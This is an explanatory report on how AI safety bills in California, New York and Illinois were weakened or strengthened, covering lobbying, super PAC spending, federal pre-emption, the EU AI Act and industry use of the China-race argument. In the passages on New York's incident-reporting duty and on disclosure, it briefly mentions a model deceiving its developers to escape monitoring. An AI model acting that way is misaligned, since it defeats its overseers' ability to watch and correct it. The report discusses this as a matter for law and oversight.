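A lobbying total doesn't show what the company wanted. OpenAI's contacts with the government that quarter covered security tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and legal protection for competitors that share information. A company could discuss all three to strengthen the rules or to weaken them. POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight.

### What election money bought in 2026

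AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign but may not coordinate with the candidate. One super PAC, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First had raised by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

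AI super PACs spent heavily on both sides of the regulation debate, although an advocate of AI regulation told POGO that all the money was on the side of "no regulation, no accountability", as Olson's theory would predict. NDTV Profit reports that Public First, which favours safety rules, spent over $63 million by its own count, and that Leading the Future, which is allied with the industry, spent at least $54 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted only independent spending reported to the election regulator by 6 November. It found that groups favouring safety rules or hostile to the AI industry spent $44.4 million and the industry's allies $27.9 million. Neither comparison includes everything that AI investors gave. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp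 and Wendler).

Leading the Future's best-known success was against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent $8 million opposing him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. But Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of major AI laws in California and Colorado.

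Leading the Future, which is on the industry's side, backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 48 were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway, and the group did worse in harder contests. Its network spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Stan (2026) also covers the defeat in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* lists two House Republicans whom the network supported and who also lost. Gage found that two smaller groups hostile to the AI industry opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Democrats did very well generally that year, so we can't tell from these results how much difference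 the money made.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers hoped, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Donors can more reliably expect politicians to listen to them. A company that wants one clause removed from a bill may need only a conversation with the right committee member, and voters are unlikely to hear about it.

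### What a fine deters

A law's effect on a company depends partly on what happens if the company breaks it. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter takes in about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of sales.

The comparison makes the law look slightly weaker than it is, because a company deciding whether to comply should compare the fine with what it would save by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model will bring in a tenth of the developer's revenue, about $130 million a week, and testing it properly would delay its release by four weeks, putting off about $520 million in sales. If the delay costs the company even a tenth of that in profit, skipping the tests saves it $52 million. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $104 million to make obeying the law cheaper. A $1 million fine would be far too small to deter a company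 that cared only about money.

Companies also have reason to obey because people harmed by an AI system can sue the developer, and the damages may be many times larger than the fine. Dickinson would rely mostly on long-standing general law like this instead of writing new rules for each technology. That should work reasonably well for an accident that injures a hundred people, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and a court can't compensate people after everyone has died. The prospect of a lawsuit may still make developers more careful in general, but it gives them no extra reason to avoid harms too large to pay for.

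Damage to a company's reputation can hurt it too. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees strongly protested the campaign against Bores. A developer's staff are hard to replace, and they might react at least as strongly if they learned that it had skipped a legally required safety test. They can only react if they find out, so a duty to publish test results can be useful even if the fine is trivial.

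An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could matter more than either. In the example above, an order to withdraw the model would cost the developer about $130 million in sales every week. A company might therefore gain more by removing the regulator's power to seek an injunction than by cutting the fine, although a smaller fine would be easier to explain in a headline. But an injunction can prevent harm only if the regulator learns of the danger and persuades a judge in time.

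### When a weaker rule is a better rule

The public may benefit when a company gets a clause removed. Dickinson expects strict AI rules to shield the largest technology companies from competition, as Stigler's theory predicts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that groups other than AI companies could also capture a central AI regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, the health-care industry and many others, who might push for strict rules that have little to do with safety.

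There is little sign that frontier developers are mainly using safety law to exclude rivals. Only three of the people whom Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run costs billions of dollars. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require whatever it already does, so that it has nothing new to pay for while its competitors have to catch up. Such a law would burden smaller companies without changing the most advanced developer's behaviour.

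A badly designed rule could even increase the danger. Dickinson argues that early regulation can lock in early designs and that agencies update their rules slowly. For example, developers might keep passing a safety test required by law long after researchers had found a better one. Rules can also push work into less regulated areas. A law that covered only released models would give developers a reason to keep their most powerful systems in-house, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. These problems are better reasons to fix such rules than to have none, because many of Dickinson's historical examples, including comic books and video games, involve mistakes that society could survive and learn from.

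Industry knowledge can also improve a bill. An engineer may be the only person involved who knows that a proposed test can't be carried out. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

### Telling dilution from correction

One test is whether a change removed a duty that would have altered a dangerous decision. Applying it means naming the decision, such as releasing a model or continuing a training run, and comparing what the company would probably have done under the old and new wording.

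If a bill requires developers to send the regulator a 400-page form that nobody will read, deleting the form is a correction, because no company would have delayed a model over it. Deleting the regulator's power to hold back a model that fails a test is dilution, even if a company's lobbyist sincerely believes that power would harm innovation. Raising the revenue threshold above which the bill applies could be either, depending on whether any newly exempt company could build a dangerous model.

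The test applies regardless of who proposed the change or why, which is an advantage because motives are hard to prove and a selfish company can be right. But it depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will often disagree about that too. For example, a legislator who thinks frontier models can't cause a catastrophe will see almost every deletion as a correction.

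Some duties also work by influencing other people's decisions. Publishing a safety report might not stop a company from releasing a model, but it could lead an insurer to refuse cover or a legislator to call a hearing. The test has to count those decisions too, or nearly all transparency rules will look worthless.

Legislators also have to consider amendments together. Suppose a bill requires outside audits and protects employees who report dangers, and either would be enough to expose a hidden problem. Removing either one looks harmless because the other remains. If legislators judge each amendment against the original bill, they can approve both removals and end up with a law under which nobody finds the problem.

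## What happened to AI safety laws after they were proposed?

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but as of December 2026 only California's SB 53 has taken effect. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The European Union has had binding rules for the most capable models since August 2025. Several of these laws began as stricter proposals, with duties that the final versions leave out.

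### California's first attempt

SB 53 followed SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a biological weapon. If so, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. If not, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and follow the regulator's guidance, and it could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of serious harm remained.

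The attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, up to 10% of the model's development cost (excluding labour) for the first and up to 30% for later ones.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, offered to support it if Wiener replaced "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Instead of prescribing precautions, the state would hold companies responsible if they caused a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that such catastrophes were still hypothetical and that developers were still working out which precautions were best. The company was well placed to judge the state of the research, but it also had an interest in keeping state officials out of its decisions.

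The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener amended the bill in August and said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin gave a reason for each change. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill and had good reason to present the amendments as harmless.

The change to the fines was probably the most serious. The February bill let the attorney general fine a developer for skipping the required protections against theft, even if nobody stole the model. The August bill allowed a fine only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although the attorney general could still ask a judge for an injunction in other cases. Calvin said the change answered concerns about premature enforcement. But a fine or lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent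 it, and the exception for imminent threats helps only if somebody outside the company notices the threat.

The developer's main duty also changed. In February, its safety plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't cause serious harm. By August, the developer had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American accident law. A developer that ran every sensible test and still missed a dangerous ability might have failed the first standard but would have met the second. Calvin explained the change by saying that models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, which is true but also a reason to worry about releasing them.

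Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division because some people he consulted feared too much bureaucracy. Its main tasks went to an existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board. A less visible change affected developers more. The February bill required developers that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability to *implement* official guidance and industry best practice, but the final text required them only to *consider* it. Anthropic had found the original arrangement too inflexible for such an early stage of AI, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

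Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury. This probably weakened the bill only slightly, because perjury covers deliberate lies and would not have sent an engineer to prison for a wrong prediction. Existing law on false statements to public agencies still applied. He also deleted a rule, unrelated to catastrophic risk, that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices.

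Some changes made the bill stricter. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers to publish their safety plans and, from 2026, to undergo an independent audit every year. Another amendment narrowed an exception for harm caused with publicly available information, so a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would still count as dangerous.

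The bill no longer specified when developers had to refrain from training a model, but it still prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. They also could not use such a model themselves, except to train or evaluate it. New York later enacted a similar prohibition but repealed it after about three months.

Anthropic (2024) wrote in August that the amended bill could meaningfully help prevent serious risks, though it still objected to the state's power over audits. Other companies remained opposed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI also opposed it.

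California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said it could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom's criticism that SB 1047 overlooked small models was fair, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, did not fix the problem. It uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for the richest developers. This suggests that small models were not the main reason for the veto.

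### SB 53

SB 53 began in 2025 as a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing facility. Wiener expanded it that summer, after experts appointed by Newsom published a report on frontier AI. The law adopts key elements of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In September, legislators removed the independent audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold in response to the bill's opponents.

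Whether SB 53 was diluted depends on what it is compared with. It is much stronger than its first draft, weaker than its July version and far weaker than SB 1047. Sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, so a comparison with the strictest draft can exaggerate what opponents achieved. But the legislature had passed SB 1047, which suggests that its prohibition on dangerous releases was more than a bargaining position.

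The enacted law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who report dangers. It does not include the audits, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points out that it also lacks the compulsory "kill switch" of earlier proposals.

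The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. Under the final text of SB 1047, the first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million for a model that needed $500 million of computing. But SB 53 has the advantage of letting the state fine a company for breaking its own plan before anybody gets hurt. Anthropic had objected to this kind of enforcement, but its objection did not prevail here, perhaps because each company writes the plan itself.

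Newsom presented SB 53 as a way to protect the public and build trust without holding back innovation. In his signing statement, he also called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York soon adopted much of the law.

### New York's three versions

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. As introduced in March 2025, the bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (New York State Senate, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from an AI system acting on its own. The bill also required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers.

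The bill no longer required audits or protected whistleblowers when the legislature passed it in June. The New York State Senate's June text still prohibited dangerous deployment and let the attorney general seek an injunction as well as a fine. Gounardes (2025) compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often make such a deal, called a chapter amendment, when they want changes to a bill that has already passed. The rewritten law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the June text with one based closely on California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

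The prohibition on deploying a dangerous model disappeared. A large developer now has to publish a plan that describes, among other things, how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must follow the plan, so a firm promise not to deploy models above a certain level of danger would be enforceable. But the developer doesn't have to make such a promise, and a cautious company's lawyers have a reason to keep the plan vague so that the company can't violate it.

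The maximum fine in New York's bill fell twice. The March text allowed fines of up to 5% of a developer's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations. A company that had spent $1 billion could have been fined $50 million for a first violation. The June text set the maximum at $10 million, and the final text lowered it to $1 million. The final section on violations also leaves out injunctions. Another New York law may partly fill this gap, because it allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, but a single model release might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

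Hochul called the final law "strong and sensible" and said it holds the biggest developers accountable, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The lower fines brought New York closer to California, which makes compliance simpler. Simpler compliance is a reasonable argument for using the same definitions and forms, but it doesn't explain why both states should use the lower fine. Critics of the June text had a stronger objection to its central prohibition. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that it gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. Legislators could have answered this by defining unreasonable risk more precisely or by naming the tests a model had to pass.

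The amendment also added several useful duties. Developers must send a new state office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. For example, they must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Developers also fund the office, which partly protects it from budget cuts.

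In both states, the decisive change came after the legislature had passed a stricter bill. A company that loses the vote in both chambers can still win by persuading the governor, which is usually much easier than winning a legislative vote.

| Clause | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| California: starting to train a model | SB 1047 prohibited training if an unreasonable risk remained | SB 53 has no such prohibition |
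| California: releasing a model | SB 1047 prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained | The developer must follow its own published plan |
| California: maximum first fine | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | $1 million |
| New York: deploying a model | Prohibited if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer must follow its own published plan |
| New York: independent audit | Every year | None required |
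| New York: maximum first fine | 5% of spending on computing for training | $1 million |

### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois modeled its law on California's but made it stricter. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in any state. The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, so it evidently had bipartisan support.

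Pritzker said the law would make Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", quoted in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) stresses that other American laws mostly rely on what developers write about themselves, while the Illinois law calls for someone else to check it.

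The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety plan. An audit would catch a company that never ran the biological weapons tests it had promised, but not necessarily one that followed a plan promising very little. Illinois also copied the low fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

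The audits are still important evidence that competition between states need not lead to ever weaker laws. Illinois required them after California and New York had both dropped them. But Illinois developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, which also gives the industry time to get the requirement repealed or pre-empted.

### Attempts to pre-empt the states

A federal law could remove all these duties at once. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, a defeat for the technology companies. The vote is weak evidence of how senators regard catastrophic risk, because the moratorium also threatened laws on many other subjects, including children's safety and AI imitations of musicians, and some of its opponents cared mainly about those.

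House Republicans considered trying again that November to pre-empt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, according to a report critical of pre-emption by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that President Trump wanted a single federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

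A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order depends on lawsuits and financial pressure. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly pre-empt state AI laws that conflict with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

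The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one that relies mainly on notifying people affected by such decisions. Replacing a discrimination law had little direct effect on catastrophic risk, but it shows that a lawsuit can be enough to make a state weaken its AI rules.

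The industry's case for pre-emption rests partly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

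The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. This could be a real burden for a small company. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports an example from the association's president, Matt Schruers: some laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. But this argument is much weaker against the frontier safety laws. The California, New York and Illinois laws share a basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and their heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. A company that large can presumably cope if one state requires an incident report in three days and another in 15.

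On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years and created federal duties in exchange. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes an audit of the leading developers twice a year, more often than Illinois requires. The sponsors argued for uniform rules and said a lasting policy had to come from both parties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

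Pre-emption of this kind could protect the public better than state law does if the federal duties were stronger than the ones they replaced. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an unnamed safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labour unions and parts of the industry opposed it too, so no single side was responsible for stopping it.

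Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would prevent states from adding substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state safety laws. In November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a plan to change the bill to "floor pre-emption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead alone, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

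Republicans still hope to pass the summer's version before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, as Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports. That version would give a federal centre for AI standards and testing $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Neither version has become law, and the other federal safety bills of late 2026 haven't either.

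### The European Union

The European rules for frontier AI grew stricter before they met serious opposition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific requirements for general-purpose models. It mainly regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added requirements for the models themselves.

In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy asked that companies regulate their own foundation models through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the danger lay in how people used AI, and that untested rules for the underlying technology would hold back European innovation. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had argued against strict rules. Rules based only on how people used AI would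 not cover a model that caused harm before anyone had bought it.

The governments didn't get what they asked for. The final Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. It presumes that these duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The governments did get a code of practice, but it helps companies show that they comply with the law and does not replace it.

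The Commission published that code in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as developers do under SB 53. They also promise that outside experts will normally test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

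That summer, more than 40 heads of European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, and those rules took effect in August 2025. In November it proposed a package of changes called the "digital omnibus". This would postpone many rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to as late as August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that companies needed technical standards in order to comply, and these weren't ready.

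The postponement covers AI used in hiring, credit, medical devices and similar areas. It may harm people, but it leaves the duties on frontier models in place. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No American state safety law explicitly gives regulators a similar power.

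### What developers still have to do

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. SB 53 requires the developer to assess the risk as its plan prescribes and to summarise the result when it releases the model. It must apply strong safeguards if its plan commits it to them, but if the plan only commits it to considering safeguards, it can consider them and release the model anyway. New York and Illinois will require additional reports from January, and Illinois will later require audits, but neither state has a general prohibition on releasing such a model. SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. Only the European rules give an official a clear power to keep the model off the market, and that power applies only in Europe.

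Most of the surviving American duties therefore concern disclosure. The loss of the two prohibitions meets the dilution test, because each could have changed a decision to release a dangerous model. The evidence that companies caused the loss is more mixed. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047 and largely got it, while the evidence that industry didn't influence the veto is Newsom's own word. In New York, the public explanation is that Hochul and the legislature negotiated the change, which doesn't show who persuaded whom.

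Disclosure can still help the public get stronger rules later. If a developer reports that a model deceived its own monitors, legislators will have evidence they lacked when they debated SB 1047, and it will be harder to argue, as Anthropic did, that catastrophes are hypothetical.

States have kept legislating. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the technology companies' trade association asked the governor to veto it. Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers this year but plans to reintroduce it. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, which may help bills like these. But Democrats already fully controlled California and New York when those states' governors rejected the strictest clauses.

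## How has the China argument been used against regulation?

American companies used China as an argument against regulation years before any state proposed a safety law for frontier AI. They first used it against privacy and antitrust law, and later made much the same argument about AI safety.

### From Beijing's plan to Facebook's notes

American talk of an AI race with China started with a plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it called AI a new focus of international competition and discussed building a first-mover advantage, but said China lagged behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips. It also included regulation, with the goal that by 2025 China would have its first AI laws and the ability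 to assess and control AI's safety.

Four months later, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, opens its timeline *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* with the speech. The forecast for 2025 was wrong, at least for the most capable models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated in May 2026 that the best American systems were still at least several months ahead.

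Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used the argument in the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from 87 million Facebook users. A senator asked what changes in the law could prevent a repeat. According to the testimony in Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*, he accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said American companies also had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Quartz pointed out that China's face-recognition companies owed their success largely to government backing, and that weaker American privacy rules would not have removed that advantage.

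In 2021, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper saying that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all 12 had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. The AI Now Institute notes that China was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which weakens the argument. President Biden also rejected the argument in an executive order that called for answering foreign monopolies with more competition at home.

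Laws on mergers, personal data and face recognition would affect competition with China in very different ways, but companies made nearly the same argument against all of them. The argument is convenient because it lets a speaker skip the hard task of showing how much a particular rule would slow American companies down.

### The argument reaches AI safety

Witnesses from the AI industry often raised rivalry with China at Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, found that the witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then took up the theme. The senators may already have held this view, so the order in which people spoke is only weak evidence that the witnesses influenced them.

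In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their legislators about SB 1047. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it, giving a different reason in his veto message.

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. But R1 can hardly have been the reason for a decision made the day it came out, so Sacks was using competition with China to justify the decision after the fact.

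In February 2025, the White House invited proposals for a national AI plan. OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) opened with Trump's stated policy of enhancing "America's global dominance". Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

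OpenAI had made a similar pitch in 2017. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch", *The New Yorker* reported.

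By 2025, leading politicians in both parties spoke of AI as a race. At a Senate hearing that May, Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Altman asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That standard could allow a law requiring companies to publish safety plans, but it would rule out a law that held back a model, even if safety tests had found the model dangerous.

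American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 about the race with China. The group's chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead". Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, promised to oppose policies that would give China "global AI superiority".

In 2026, some campaigners began to attack supporters of regulation as well as the rules themselves. American Edge Project's chief executive wrote that Beijing was trying to talk Americans into "handcuffing ourselves" by encouraging opposition to data centres. Industry allies also criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, reported that experts found it far-fetched to attribute the backlash to China. Samm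 Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, thought Chinese state media were probably just exploiting a dispute that Americans had started. Legislators can answer a claim that a bill would slow American companies by estimating the delay, but they will find it much harder to disprove a claim that the bill's supporters are repeating propaganda.

### Who promoted the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, examined the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue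 against stronger oversight.

Transformer's history of the narrative draws on a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, the article's author, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace how the technology industry has used the idea of a race, and the article follows it through advertisements, testimony, policy submissions and government appointments. This kind of history is a good way to find out who made the argument and what they wanted at the time. It can't show what officials would have done if nobody had made the argument, and it gives little evidence of how often companies lobbied successfully without mentioning China.

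Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion also applies only to a race to superintelligence, and China could be competing in AI without trying to build superintelligence. Its government described AI as a field of international competition in the 2017 plan, and in 2018 President Xi told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies.

The Transformer article discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is its publisher's main funder and also funds the journalism centre where the author works. It also notes the foundation's close links with Anthropic and its past $30 million grant to OpenAI. The foundation is concerned with catastrophic risk, so readers might expect its grantees to favour AI regulation. But it also funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, two research organisations that the article lists among those that seem to have shaped the Biden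 administration's belief in a race. The author's willingness to criticise organisations with the same funder makes that part of the account more credible.

The China argument could be true even if companies promoted it purely for money. But their financial interest is a reason to look for independent assessments and to check whether the argument's proponents act as if they believe it. One test is whether AI companies and their allies still worry about China when doing so would cost them sales.

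### Selling chips to China

Developers train frontier models on large numbers of advanced chips, and most of the best chips come from American companies, above all Nvidia. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the effects of chip sales and safety rules. It estimates that laws like SB 53 add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that audits and location tracking for chips might add another 1%. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. If training cost 2% more, American developers could train models about 9.8 times as large as China's (10 ÷ 1.02) instead of ten times.

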